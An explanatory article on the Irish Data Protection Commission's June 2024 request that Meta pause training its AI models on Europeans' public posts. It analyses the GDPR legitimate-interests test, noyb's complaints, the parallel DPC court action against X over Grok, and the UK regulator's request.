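# Ireland's Data Protection Commission and Meta's June 2024 pause on training AI with Europeans' posts

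## What Meta planned and the legal test it had to pass

In May 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began telling its European users that from 26 June it would train its AI models on their public posts without asking for their consent. On 6 June noyb, a Vienna-based privacy group chaired by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints against the plan in eleven countries. On 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC).

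### How a post becomes part of a model

The plan was to train Llama, Meta's family of large language models (LLMs). An LLM learns from vast amounts of text to predict the most plausible next word, as ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data* explained. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right word more likely. It repeats this across the whole dataset. The software can link a photo's pixels to a caption in much the same way.

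Training on a post slightly changes the model's parameters, as does training on everything else in the dataset, so the finished model normally has no separate record of the post that an engineer could find and delete. Deleting the original from Facebook afterwards does not change the parameters. On 12 June, the Commissioner for Data Protection in Hamburg, a German city-state, urged people to object before training began because the result "cannot simply be reversed" (*AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook*, 2024). The straightforward remedy is to train again without the data, which is expensive for a large model.

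Meta answered that a model is not a database of individuals and that training identifies patterns, such as colloquial phrases. That fairly describes the purpose of training, but it doesn't establish what the parameters retain. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, addressed this question six months after the pause. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even when nobody designed the model to reveal it, and that people can sometimes extract it. According to the opinion, whether a model is anonymous should be assessed case by case.

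### Whose rules applied

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) applies in the EU and in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein (together, the EU/EEA). Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", which includes a name, a recognisable face or a comment under a username. "Processing" covers almost anything a company can do with such data, from collecting it to erasing it.

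Public posts get no general exemption. A company that copies them into a training dataset is processing personal data, and Article 6 forbids this unless the company has one of six legal bases: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. Meta relied on the last of these. (The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, which Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2025) marks up article by article. The provisions described here are the ones that applied in 2024.)

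A company that operates across the EU deals chiefly with one regulator, its lead supervisory authority, which is the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment. Meta's main EU establishment is in Dublin, so the DPC is its lead authority, and Article 56 makes the DPC Meta's "sole interlocutor" for cross-border processing. noyb's *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* lists Meta Platforms Ireland Limited as the controller, the legal entity answerable for the data.

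Under Article 60, however, the DPC must share information with the other authorities concerned, send them its draft decisions and take due account of their views. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection pointed out that the DPC could suspend or prohibit the training for the whole EU/EEA. The United Kingdom was outside this arrangement, with its own version of the GDPR and its own regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

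### What Meta said it would do

Meta gave its fullest public account of the plan on 10 June, four days after the complaints. *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024), by the company's global engagement director for privacy policy, said the training data would include public posts, public comments, and public photos with their captions, from users over 18. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection defines a post as public if the user's settings do not restrict who can see it.

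Meta would leave out private messages between friends and family, and everything from the accounts of Europeans under 18. The age limit applied only to the account holder, so the plan as described still covered public photos of children posted by their parents. Fratta also expected Meta to use other content in future, such as people's interactions with its AI features and their chats with businesses that use Meta's AI.

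Earlier descriptions of the plan didn't quite match this. The DPC told Euronews that, according to Meta, the training would use "posts not comments", but Fratta's list included comments. Instagram's help centre already listed messages to an AI among the information Meta could use. It is unclear whether the plan had changed or Meta had described it loosely.

According to Meta, writing on 14 June, European regulators had known of the plan since March. The DPC said Meta then delayed the launch while it answered a number of the regulator's enquiries. Meta began notifying users on 22 May, 35 days before the start date of 26 June, though the DPC spoke of four weeks' notice. People notified later had less time. By Fratta's count, Meta had sent more than two billion in-app notifications and emails by 10 June. noyb's *Complaint* to the Irish regulator puts the number of people affected in the EU/EEA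 at more than 400 million, so many of them must have received several messages.

Each notice linked to a form that let users object to Meta training on their data. Fratta said the form was easier to use than those of Meta's competitors because it took three clicks to reach, had fewer fields, and used simpler language. If a user submitted it before training began, Meta would exclude their data from that round of training and all future ones.

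The objection form asked users for their country, an email address and an explanation of how the processing affected them, with an optional box for further information, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. Meta's email to users, reproduced in 9to5Mac's *Meta is using your data to train AI models* (2024), contained the phrase "if your objection is honoured", which suggested that Meta might refuse. But the 9to5Mac reporter objected and received approval at once, and Fratta wrote on 10 June that Meta was honouring all European objections. Schrems complained in the BBC's *Plans to use Facebook and Instagram posts to train AI criticised* that Meta made users "beg to be excluded". The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* lists an easier form among the later improvements.

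Meta mainly argued, through Fratta, that without Europeans' posts its models would not accurately understand regional languages, cultures or the topics people were discussing. Fratta also argued that legitimate interests, as a legal basis, struck the best balance for handling public data "at the scale necessary to train AI models", and that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data.

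That last argument is the weakest. Other companies' conduct is evidence of what is common in the industry, but it is little evidence of what is lawful. Regulators were also scrutinizing those companies. The law blog Data Protection Report's *The EDPB opinion on training AI models using personal data* (2025) says that the DPC questioned Google as well as Meta and X during 2024 about training LLMs, and that Italy's regulator announced a €15 million fine on OpenAI that December, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

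### The three steps of legitimate interests

Article 6(1)(f) allows a company to use personal data without consent only if the company pursues a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned do not override that interest. The company has to assess these conditions before it starts processing, write the assessment down, and be able to prove it to the regulator.

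The EDPB's account of how this test applies to AI models dates from December 2024, so Meta did not have it in June. However, its steps were already settled by the regulation and judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

**The interest must be lawful**, precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. This is the easiest step. A company meets it mostly by describing what kind of model it is building, what the model will do, and whether others will receive it. The EDPB gives a conversational agent that assists users as an example of an interest that may qualify, and Meta's AI assistant fits that example well.

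The precision of Meta's stated purpose was more of a problem. In its notice, Meta said it would use information to "develop and improve AI at Meta", and the Hamburg authority found the company "only very vague" about the technology behind that phrase. Meta also releases Llama openly, so the purpose extends to whatever outside developers do with the model.

To assess **necessity**, the regulator asks whether the processing will achieve its purpose and whether a less intrusive method would do so just as effectively. If a model trained without personal data would work just as well, using personal data is unnecessary, even if it is useful to the company.

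A company could present test results comparing a model trained on the posts with one trained on other European text. It could explain why a smaller sample would not be enough, or why it cannot use anonymous or synthetic data, and show what it filters out before training. Fratta's post has none of this. It makes a plausible case that a model needs European material to serve Europeans, but that is far from showing that Meta needs the public posts of every adult user who doesn't object. Meta may have given the DPC more than it published.

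In February 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that its platforms held "hundreds of billions of publicly shared images", the BBC reported. A collection of that size is valuable for training, which helps Meta's case at this step, but it also puts a heavy burden on the company because Article 5 limits the personal data it may use to what its purpose requires.

The last step, the balancing test, weighs the company's interest against the effect on people. The factors include how revealing the data is, how much of it the company takes, whether children are involved, and what could happen if the model later reproduces it. The outcome also depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. Under recital 47 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, this means what they could expect when the company collected the data.

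This was awkward for Meta because its plan covered posts going back years. Someone who shared a photo in 2012 could expect strangers to see it, but it is much harder to argue that they could expect it to train a language model, and a notice in 2024 cannot change what they expected then. The EDPB adds that a statement in a privacy policy does not by itself create the expectation. In Meta's favour, the users had made the posts public themselves, and Meta had a direct relationship with them and could tell them about the plan.

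The closest judicial guidance was the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. The court accepted that "product improvement" could in principle be a legitimate interest, but found it "doubtful" that this interest could override those of users, given the scale of the processing, its impact and the fact that users could not reasonably expect it. The same three factors were present in June 2024, although the judgment did not decide whether Meta's plan was lawful because the case was not about training AI.

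A company can use safeguards to help its case in the balancing test, but only if they go beyond what the law already requires. The EDPB's suggestions include replacing real names with fake ones, leaving time between collecting the data and using it, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start. Evidence for the safeguards would include risk assessments and tests of whether outsiders can extract personal data from the model.

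Article 21 gives everyone a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests, but "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation", and the company may continue if it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's. Meta therefore had a legal reason to ask for an explanation on its form. The right to object is absolute only for direct marketing, so 9to5Mac overstated the law when it told readers that Meta had to accept every opt-out. A promise to honour every objection, like the one Fratta made on 10 June, counts in Meta's favour when its interests are weighed against users', but a form that only carries out Article 21 does not.

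Passing all three steps would not have been enough for special category data, which reveals such things as health, religion, ethnicity or political opinions. Article 9 prohibits the use of this data unless a separate exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", which may well include a user's open posts about their own illness. But the Court of Justice held in the same 2023 judgment that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one sensitive item lacks an exception. That rule is very demanding for a company gathering billions of posts. The EDPB restated it in its opinion but did not examine how it applies to AI training.

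Under legitimate interests, a user who never opened Meta's notice was included in the training data by default. Consent would have kept that user out, because it requires a clear affirmative act, and under recital 32 silence or inactivity does not count. Meta would also have had to be able to prove that each person had agreed, and to let people withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. It would surely have ended up with far less data.

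Someone who withdraws consent after training faces the same technical obstacle as someone who objects late, and under Article 7 the earlier processing remains lawful. In June 2024 it was unsettled which of the two bases the law required. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection wrote that the European authorities were still clarifying the question.

### An invented example: the holiday photo

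Suppose that Anna, an adult with a public Instagram account, posted a photo in 2019 of herself at the beach with her friend Ben, who has never had a Meta account. The caption reads, "Ben's first swim since the operation."

The first step is no harder for this photo than for any other, since Meta's interest in building an assistant does not depend on what the picture shows. Necessity is harder to show because one photo adds almost nothing to a model. Meta would have to defend the collection as a whole and explain why it could not at least swap Ben's name for another, since a model learns as much about English captions from a false name as from a real one.

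Anna's and Ben's interests weigh differently in the balancing test. Anna chose to publish the photo, received a notice and could object. The main point in her favour is that she could hardly have foreseen this use in 2019. Ben did not choose to publish the photo, has no relationship with Meta, received no notice and may not know that the picture is online. The EDPB tells regulators to consider whether people know their data is online.

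The caption also reveals something about Ben's health, and Anna, not Ben, made that public. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public about themselves is therefore of little use to Meta. The image alone is less of a problem, because under recital 51 a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by specific technical means to identify a person.

Ben has rights of his own against Meta. Article 14 of the GDPR obliges a company to inform people whose data it got from somebody else, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Meta could probably argue that it cannot contact Ben, but it would then have to protect his interests in other ways, such as publishing the information. Anna may owe him nothing under the GDPR because it exempts purely personal or household activity, but that exemption does not cover Meta.

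Anna's objection would protect Ben only partly. Fratta promised to leave out the data of the person who objects, which should remove what Anna posted. But if a third friend on the same trip published a similar picture, both Ben and Anna would still be in the training data. The BBC reported that Meta acknowledged it might still use information about people who had no account, or who had successfully objected, if they appeared in an image that someone else shared publicly.

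Ben could try to object himself, since Article 21 protects anyone whose data a company uses on this basis. Meta would then have to find him in other people's photos. A search by name would miss every picture without a caption, and a search by face would involve biometric identification, which Article 9 restricts. The gap persisted beyond the original plan. In November 2025, PolitiFact reported that Meta's AI might still use information about people without accounts when it appeared in other users' public posts.

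## The complaints in eleven countries

On 6 June 2024, 20 days before the training was due to start, noyb filed complaints with the regulators of Norway and ten EU countries: Ireland, Germany, Austria, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Spain, Italy, Greece and Poland (noyb, 2024). It acted for a local user in each country. The Norwegian Consumer Council joined the complaint in Norway, and noyb filed the German complaint with the Hamburg authority.

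In the 36-page Irish version of the complaint, noyb asked the regulator to stop the training at once, investigate, and then forbid Meta from using personal data for "undefined" AI technology without opt-in consent. noyb also wanted the regulator to obtain Meta's written assessment of its legitimate interests, which Meta had not disclosed. Meta told Euronews that it was committed to "ensuring that our approach complies with local privacy laws".

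### Whether the advertising ruling covers training

noyb leaned most heavily on C-252/21, the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in Meta's dispute with the German competition authority. The court held there that Facebook's users, although they pay nothing, cannot reasonably expect Meta to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent. Their interests override Meta's, so Meta could not rely on legitimate interests for that purpose. noyb reasoned that training must fail too. Users at least knew that Facebook lived off advertising, whereas nobody who joined in 2007 could have expected their posts to train an AI system.

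noyb overstated the judgment when it wrote that, according to the court, personalised advertising "is not a 'legitimate interest'". In the passage that noyb quotes, the court weighs Meta's interest against the users' and finds theirs heavier. That is the balancing test, and its result depends on the facts. Personalised advertising uses a person's data to target that same person. Training on public posts is meant to produce general patterns of language, so the effect on any one user is normally smaller. But the court's point about expectations fits training at least as well as advertising.

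In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer association's request for an injunction against Meta and held that the company's approach complied with the GDPR, according to Freshfields (2025), a law firm that found the ruling convincing. The court assessed the version of the plan that Meta announced in 2025.

noyb had a further argument, that Meta had collected much of the data unlawfully in the first place. On this view Meta had no valid consent before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and no proper legal basis for large parts of its collection from then until November 2023, when it began asking users to accept personalised advertising or pay. The argument has some force against data that Meta gathered for advertising. It has less against a post that a user wrote and wanted Meta to display.

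### What Meta could use, and for what

Meta said in its new privacy policy that its legitimate interest was "to develop and improve artificial intelligence technology", for its own products and for third parties. noyb objected that this was a means, not a purpose, and compared it to giving "airplane" as the aim of a trip to Paris. noyb also listed uses that the wording would allow, from photo filters to credit ranking and military drones.

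noyb mentioned drones for effect. Meta had described its plans more narrowly elsewhere, and the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection quoted it as referring to "generative AI features and experiences", including its assistant and creative tools, and the models behind them. Still, Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company to tell people the purposes for which it will use their data, and the privacy policy was the formal place to do so. noyb also pointed out that nobody can judge whether data is necessary for an unspecified purpose. It weakened this point by adding that some kinds of AI do not learn from past experience at all, which is true but does not apply to language models.

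noyb told the press that Meta wanted "all public and non-public user data that it has collected since 2007", but Meta said it would train on public content.

noyb's reading had a basis in Meta's own text. On its page about generative AI, Meta wrote that it used "information shared on Meta's Products and services", such as posts or photos and their captions. It excluded private messages with friends and family, but did not limit the rest to public material. noyb concluded that closed groups, chats with businesses and long-abandoned accounts were all included.

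Yet the Irish complaint also reproduces a statement that Meta had told the DPC it would use only posts that EU users shared "to a public audience" at the time of training. Users could therefore have kept old posts out by making them private first. noyb still based part of its case on private photos, likes and tracking data from other websites. Like the statement, the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes Meta's plans as covering public content shared by adults.

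noyb was probably wrong about what Meta would do that June, but it had a reasonable reading of what the policy left Meta free to do. Fratta's post of 10 June then confirmed the limit to public posts. Two days afterwards noyb wrote again to several authorities about Meta's public statements, which noyb called "misleading" in its record of the Italian case.

If Meta used only public content, noyb's arguments about private data did not apply, but its arguments about old posts, vague purposes and the opt-out still did.

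### Sensitive data

noyb maintained that Meta could not separate special category data from everything else. If so, the rule on mixed datasets in C-252/21 could extend the Article 9 prohibition to the whole collection. As evidence noyb cited Austria's Supreme Court, which had written in another case that Meta's processing "does not distinguish between 'simple' personal data and 'sensitive' data". That described systems Meta already ran. It suggests that Meta had no ready-made way to sort the data, but Meta could in principle have built a filter for the training set.

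In C-252/21, the court said that users manifestly make information public when they explicitly choose, for instance through their settings, to open it to an unlimited number of people. noyb quoted this passage to show that the law protects non-public data. The passage also helps Meta when a post's author knowingly set it to "public", but only for what the author disclosed about themselves.

The DPC might already have looked into Meta's handling of such data. In two 2022 decisions, on Facebook and Instagram, the EDPB had told it to investigate. The DPC asked the EU's General Court to annul that instruction and was still waiting for judgment when noyb filed its complaints. It lost in January 2025, when the court held that the EDPB may require a national regulator to conduct fresh investigations, as reported in The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog's case against EU data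 board* (2025).

### Objecting, and what happened afterwards

noyb followed the route from Meta's email to the objection form. The subject line mentioned neither AI nor the right to object. The link led to a login page, and after logging in users landed on their newsfeed, so they had to return to the email and click again. Fratta's count of three clicks presumably started from somewhere more convenient. The form then asked for a country and an email address, both of which Meta already had, and for reasons. When noyb entered "no reasons given", Meta approved the objection within 50 seconds.

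That speed supports Meta's statement that it was honouring every objection. It also makes it unclear why the form asked for reasons. Article 21 allowed Meta to ask, but Article 12 requires a company to make people's rights easier to exercise, and Meta was evidently not weighing the answers. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* (2024) accused the company of making the process "deliberately cumbersome". noyb proposed a single click instead, like the unsubscribe link in a newsletter.

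Meta had a second form for personal data it had obtained from outside its platforms. The link to this form was near the end of a long information page. To use it, people had to find their own data in an AI system's output and upload a screenshot, so they could complain about a result but not keep their data out of training.

noyb went further and argued that Meta could not rely on legitimate interests at all, because it could not remove an objector from other people's posts. That is a lot to build on one gap, but the gap was real. When Meta announced its 2025 plan, Tobias Judin of the Norwegian data protection authority raised the same concern in Digi.no's *Datatilsynet bekymret over Meta-trening av KI-modeller i Europa*.

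Meta wrote on the main form that it would apply a successful objection "going forward". noyb took this to mean that Meta would never remove data from a model it had already trained, in breach of the right to erasure in Article 17. That would be a breach only if the model still contained the person's data. noyb did not need to settle that question in June 2024, because it could argue for a quick halt on the grounds that the training might be irreversible.

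### The urgency procedure

In cross-border cases the other authorities normally wait for the lead authority's draft decision. Article 66 of the GDPR lets them act sooner in exceptional circumstances:

1. An authority whose residents are affected can immediately order provisional measures if it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The order applies only in its own country and lasts at most three months. The authority must give its reasons to the EDPB, the European Commission and the other authorities concerned.
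2. If it thinks final measures are urgently needed, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or an urgent binding decision. An authority can also go to the EDPB when the competent regulator has failed to act.
3. The EDPB decides within two weeks, by simple majority.
4. If the decision is binding and calls for final measures, the lead authority has to adopt them, and they can cover the whole EU/EEA.

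This explains why noyb filed in so many places. A halt ordered by one national authority would protect only that country's users, but any authority willing to act could take the matter to the EDPB. In Norway, noyb asked first for an Article 66 decision. In Ireland, it asked the DPC to use its ordinary powers, because a lead authority does not need the Article 66 exception.

An ordinary complaint would have taken too long, because Meta was less than three weeks from starting and noyb calculated that its cases at the DPC had so far taken more than a year and four months on average. If the plan later proved lawful, a halt would only delay Meta, but without one, users might never be able to remove their data.

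noyb cited two earlier urgent decisions involving Meta, but only one of them was encouraging. In 2021 the Hamburg authority sought final measures over Facebook's use of WhatsApp data. The EDPB refused, finding that Hamburg had shown neither an infringement nor urgency, and asked the DPC to investigate instead. The second request came from Norway, which had temporarily banned Meta's personalised advertising where the company relied on contract or legitimate interests. In the EDPB's *Urgent Binding Decision 1/2023* (2023), adopted that October, the board told the DPC to extend the ban to the whole EU/EEA.

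Noyb could not force any regulator to act. The passages it quoted from Court of Justice judgments on a regulator's duty to act concern regulators that have already investigated and found a problem. In June 2024, no regulator had done that for Meta's training plan.

Two authorities warned the public. noyb reported that on 4 June, before the complaints, Norway's authority wrote that it was "doubtful" ("tvilsomt") whether Meta's approach was legal. According to the Norwegian Consumer Council, the authority had also said that it had the tools to stop Meta if the practice proved illegal. It also published a guide to opting out. On 12 June, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, advised people to object, partly because of "many unresolved legal and factual questions". His office had by then contacted the DPC and wanted one assessment for all of Europe. No authority is known to have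 ordered a halt under Article 66 before Meta paused the plan on 14 June.

### What became of the complaints

The pause removed the deadline that the urgency requests depended on. According to noyb, the Hamburg authority said on 17 June that it would not consider an urgency procedure, and Austria's authority rejected the request on 9 August, saying that individuals have no right to demand the procedure and that Meta had already stopped.

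At least five authorities then sent the complaints they had received to the DPC, which noyb had hoped to bypass. The dates below come from noyb's case pages, including *C081-01 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* for Norway and *C081-07 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* for the Netherlands. Several entries are old, so later decisions may exist.

| Country | Last known step | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
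| Ireland | DPC decision, 16 March 2026 | Lost, according to noyb |
| Spain | Complaint sent to the DPC by 3 July 2024; further submissions in 2025 | Lost and closed, according to noyb |
| Norway | Complaint sent to the DPC by 2 September 2024; noyb received a preliminary draft decision on 20 May 2025 | Pending in mid-2025 |
| Austria | Complaint sent to the DPC on 30 August 2024 | Pending in early 2025 |
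| Italy | Complaint sent to the DPC on 31 July 2024 | Pending in early 2025 |
| Netherlands | Complaint sent to the DPC by 2 September 2024 | Pending in March 2025 |
| Germany (Hamburg) | Urgency procedure declined, 17 June 2024 | Unknown |
| Greece | Receipt confirmed by phone, 10 June 2024 | Pending in July 2024, according to noyb |
| Belgium, France, Poland | None known | Unknown |

In the Irish case, the DPC sent noyb a preliminary draft decision on 23 April 2025, and noyb replied a week later. The final decision came almost eleven months after that. noyb does not say why it lost, and no published text of the decision is known. The DPC may have rejected noyb's arguments or decided the complaint on a narrower ground, such as that Meta had abandoned the 2024 start date.

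Therefore, the outcome alone does not show that the plan was lawful. In its annual report, published three months after the decision, the Data Protection Commission wrote that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of personal data for training.

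## How the plan was halted in Ireland and the United Kingdom

Meta paused its plan because the Irish and British regulators asked it to. The Irish request resulted from talks that had begun in March, before noyb filed any complaints.

### From March to 14 June

The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2024* gives the fullest official account of those talks. In March, Meta told the DPC that it would train AI models on users' personal data and rely on legitimate interests. The DPC raised several concerns, and Meta changed its launch plans to include notifying users directly, publishing more material about its generative AI, and giving people a practical way to object and at least four weeks to use it before training began.

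The DPC had therefore known the intended legal basis for around two months when Meta began sending the notices on 22 May. Until then it had negotiated with Meta over how the company would inform users and let them object, but it is not known to have told Meta to hold off.

Almost as soon as Meta announced the change, the DPC began receiving reports that people in some countries could not open the objection form and that nobody could object through the mobile app. Some users who completed the form got an error message or never heard whether their objection had succeeded.

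If these faults stopped someone from objecting by 26 June, their posts might have stayed in a model permanently. The form did work for some people, including noyb.

After "intensive engagement" with Meta, the DPC asked the company in June to pause. The DPC said it wanted to give itself and the other European authorities time to evaluate whether legitimate interests was the correct legal basis. It also called several "rapid response meetings" to keep those authorities informed.

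In an update of 27 June, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection wrote that Meta had postponed the training after a meeting with the DPC on 13 June. The update did not describe what was discussed.

The announcements came the next day, a Friday. Meta posted its update at 7:30 a.m. in California (3:30 p.m. in Dublin). The meeting the day before explains the timing at least as well as noyb's (2024) suspicion that Meta had picked the end of the week so that the news would get less attention.

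### A "decision" or a "request"

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause its plans" in a three-sentence statement, *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), which did not mention any request for a pause. In its update to Fratta's post, Meta said it was "disappointed by the request" from the DPC, which it understood to be acting "on behalf of the European DPAs" (data protection authorities).

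Meta's wording was the more informative, and the DPC later confirmed it. The regulator has nevertheless described the same event in several ways:

| DPC document | How the DPC describes the pause |
|---|---|
| Statement of 14 June 2024 | A "decision by Meta" after "intensive engagement" |
| Statement of 21 May 2025 | The DPC communicated its concerns, and Meta then "informed" it of the pause |
| Annual report for 2024 | The DPC "requested" a pause, and Meta agreed to "voluntarily pause" |
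| Annual report for 2025 | Meta paused "having agreed to the DPC's original request" |

These descriptions are compatible, since a company that agrees to a request has also made a decision. The DPC asked Meta to pause, and Meta agreed, though it could have refused. The DPC published no order, made no finding that Meta had broken the GDPR and imposed no fine. Meta conceded nothing and wrote that it remained "highly confident" that its approach was lawful. There was no DPC decision that Meta could appeal or that a user could ask a court to enforce.

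### The formal routes

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a regulator can warn a company that planned processing is likely to break the law, order changes, or impose a temporary or permanent ban. Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's AI Arriving in Europe* notes that noyb had asked for a preliminary stop under this article.

A ban would have bound Meta, unlike a request, and the DPC would have had to give its reasons. But other data protection authorities normally have four weeks to object to a lead authority's draft decision, and on 14 June only 12 days remained before training was due to start. Meta could also have challenged a ban in court.

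Irish law also gives the DPC a faster route, through the High Court. Under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018 (Irish Statute Book, *Circumstances in which application may be made to the High Court*), when the DPC sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, it can notify the company and then ask the court to suspend, restrict or prohibit the processing for a set period or until a specified event.

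If that is too slow, the DPC can apply without the company present, using a sworn statement. An interim order obtained this way takes effect as soon as the company learns of it and lasts at most seven working days. The DPC does not have to complete an investigation first, because section 134 is meant to keep the situation unchanged until the DPC takes further steps under data protection law.

In June 2024 the DPC had never used section 134. It did so less than eight weeks later, against X.

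### The case against X

X, formerly Twitter, wanted to train its AI tool Grok on its users' public posts. The early stages of its plan closely resembled those of Meta's. X gave the DPC its risk assessment and its case for legitimate interests in December 2023, and the DPC raised problems with transparency and sensitive data. X identified safeguards, including an opt-out, that it should have had in place before it started.

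In July 2024, however, the DPC learned that X had begun processing the posts without completing those safeguards. It asked X to stop, but X refused. The Irish Times' *Irish watchdog takes court action against Twitter over AI user data concerns* (2024) reports that, according to the DPC's case, X also refused to postpone the next version of Grok.

The main hearing took place on 8 August. X's lawyers asked for more time, as The Journal's *X gives undertaking to High Court to temporarily cease processing data* reported. They called the orders the DPC wanted "draconian", warned that X might be unable to provide its service in the EU/EEA, and said it had used less than 0.001% of European users' public posts.

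The judge, Leonie Reynolds, was more concerned that X had started using the posts in May but did not add a dedicated opt-out until mid-July. Because of "a technical mistake", some users did not get it immediately. X argued that users could already object by making their accounts private or contacting the company. Reynolds would not adjourn the case without an undertaking, so X promised that at 10:30 the next morning it would stop using posts from 7 May to 1 August.

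On 4 September X made the undertaking permanent, and its lawyer told the court that it had already deleted the data. The DPC agreed to end the case without a court order, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). X maintained throughout that it had complied with the GDPR.

By going to court, the DPC got a firmer promise than it had from Meta, because a company that breaks an undertaking to a court risks being held in contempt. Some of the reasoning also became public when the Data Protection Commission (2024) published Reynolds's explanation of why the matter was urgent, whereas its statement on Meta had not mentioned the faulty form.

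But the DPC had sought an order covering X's use of personal data for any AI training, and the undertaking covered only posts from less than three months. The reported terms did not require X to withdraw or retrain any model already trained on those posts. The court never ruled on whether X could rely on legitimate interests.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) made its request before Meta had begun training, and it reported that, because of the pause, Meta used no EU/EEA user data for AI training. The request also let the DPC avoid a hearing it might have lost. In June, it would have been using a power for the first time, against a company that had notified its users and had not yet started training.

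A request works only if the company agrees to it. The DPC made much the same request to Meta and X, but X refused, and the DPC obtained nothing from it until it went to court. After August 2024, any company that received such a request knew that the DPC was prepared to go to court.

Fortune (2024) reported that the case did not satisfy noyb, which filed complaints against X in eight countries on 12 August. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into Google's AI training in 2024 and one into X's in 2025. It lists no new inquiry into Meta's AI training for either year.

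### The British request

The ICO, the UK's regulator, separately asked Meta to pause its plans, passing on concerns from users in the UK. It announced the result on the same Friday. In the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI with* (2024), Stephen Almond, its executive director for regulatory risk, said he was pleased that Meta had "responded to our request to pause and review" the plans.

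Meta instead attributed the delay to the DPC and added that the extra time would "also enable us to address specific requests" from the ICO before training started. Almond's statement shows that the ICO had itself asked for a pause, although Meta's wording alone makes the British pause sound like a by-product of the Irish one. The statement does not show whether Meta would have gone ahead in Britain if only the DPC had objected.

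Like the DPC, the ICO announced no order or finding. Almond said the ICO would keep monitoring the major developers of generative AI, including Meta, and reviewing their safeguards.

### Meta's objections and noyb's answer

Meta called the request "a step backwards for European innovation" and for competition in AI development, and complained that it had already taken regulators' feedback into account. It wrote that without local information it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", so it would not launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe for now.

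The last step, holding back the assistant, was Meta's own choice. The DPC describes its request as concerning training on EU/EEA users' data, not the launch of an assistant.

noyb replied that Meta could simply ask people for consent. Schrems compared Meta's statement to "collective punishment", in which a whole continent loses a product because one European insists on their rights. Consent would indeed have answered the main legal objection, but Meta would have lost the posts of everyone who never replied.

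Schrems also warned that Meta had not changed its privacy policy to make the commitment legally binding. noyb therefore called the pause only a "preliminary" win and said its complaints still required decisions.

Meta changed the policy on 26 June, the date it had originally planned to start training. According to the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, Meta announced that it would inform users before it began using their data and would then explain how to object. In the meantime, the policy linked only to the form for data from third-party websites, and no longer to the form for users who wanted to keep their own Facebook posts out of future training. Schrems was right that the pause depended on Meta keeping its word, although Meta is not known to have broken it.

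### Criticism of the European system

Arnal (2025), of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, made a broader criticism in *AI at Risk in the EU*, blaming the way European authorities apply the GDPR rather than the regulation itself. Arnal counted 46 authorities that might interpret it differently, including 27 national ones in the EU, 16 in the German states, and those of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The UK had broadly the same law but a single regulator, and Meta announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead with the training there. The EU's authorities took until December to agree on a non-binding opinion.

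Arnal also cited a letter in which the chief executives of Ericsson, Spotify and Thyssenkrupp, and others, made a similar complaint. Arnal argued that large technology companies can afford to interpret unclear rules and fight over them in court, but that start-ups often cannot.

The complaint about delay is fair, but fragmentation is a weaker explanation for the halt, because one authority made the request and Meta applied it across the whole EU/EEA. The British comparison is also less clear-cut than it looks, because Arnal acknowledged that the ICO had given Meta no regulatory approval but later in the same article referred to "the subsequent approval by UK authorities".

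Arnal proposed giving the EDPB more resources and more power to make binding decisions. This would probably have produced an answer sooner, though not necessarily one that Meta liked. The EDPB's 2023 binding decision on personalised advertising had gone against the company.

### Why the DPC asked

On the day of the pause, noyb accused the DPC of a "U-turn", saying it had "initially approved" the plan and then given way when other regulators pushed back. Silicon Republic's *Meta faces EU complaints over plans to use personal data for AI* reported that noyb had earlier alleged a "deal" between the DPC and Meta. heise online's *Meta cancels AI training with data under GDPR for the time being* also reported that the DPC had at first wanted to approve the plan, and that it did not explain why it changed its position.

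The Data Protection Commission is not known to have approved the plan. Meta would have had good reason to mention an approval when it complained about the request on 14 June, but it claimed only that it had incorporated feedback and that the authorities had known of the plan since March. The Commission maintains that its talks with companies do not amount to "advance approval". However, it seems to have been ready to let the training start, since it had negotiated the notice period that Meta was using.

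In its statement of May 2025, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) said that it found problems while reviewing Meta's correspondence and raised them, after which Meta told it of the pause. The DPC's annual report for 2024 also includes users' reports about the form. The DPC's account does not mention any pressure.

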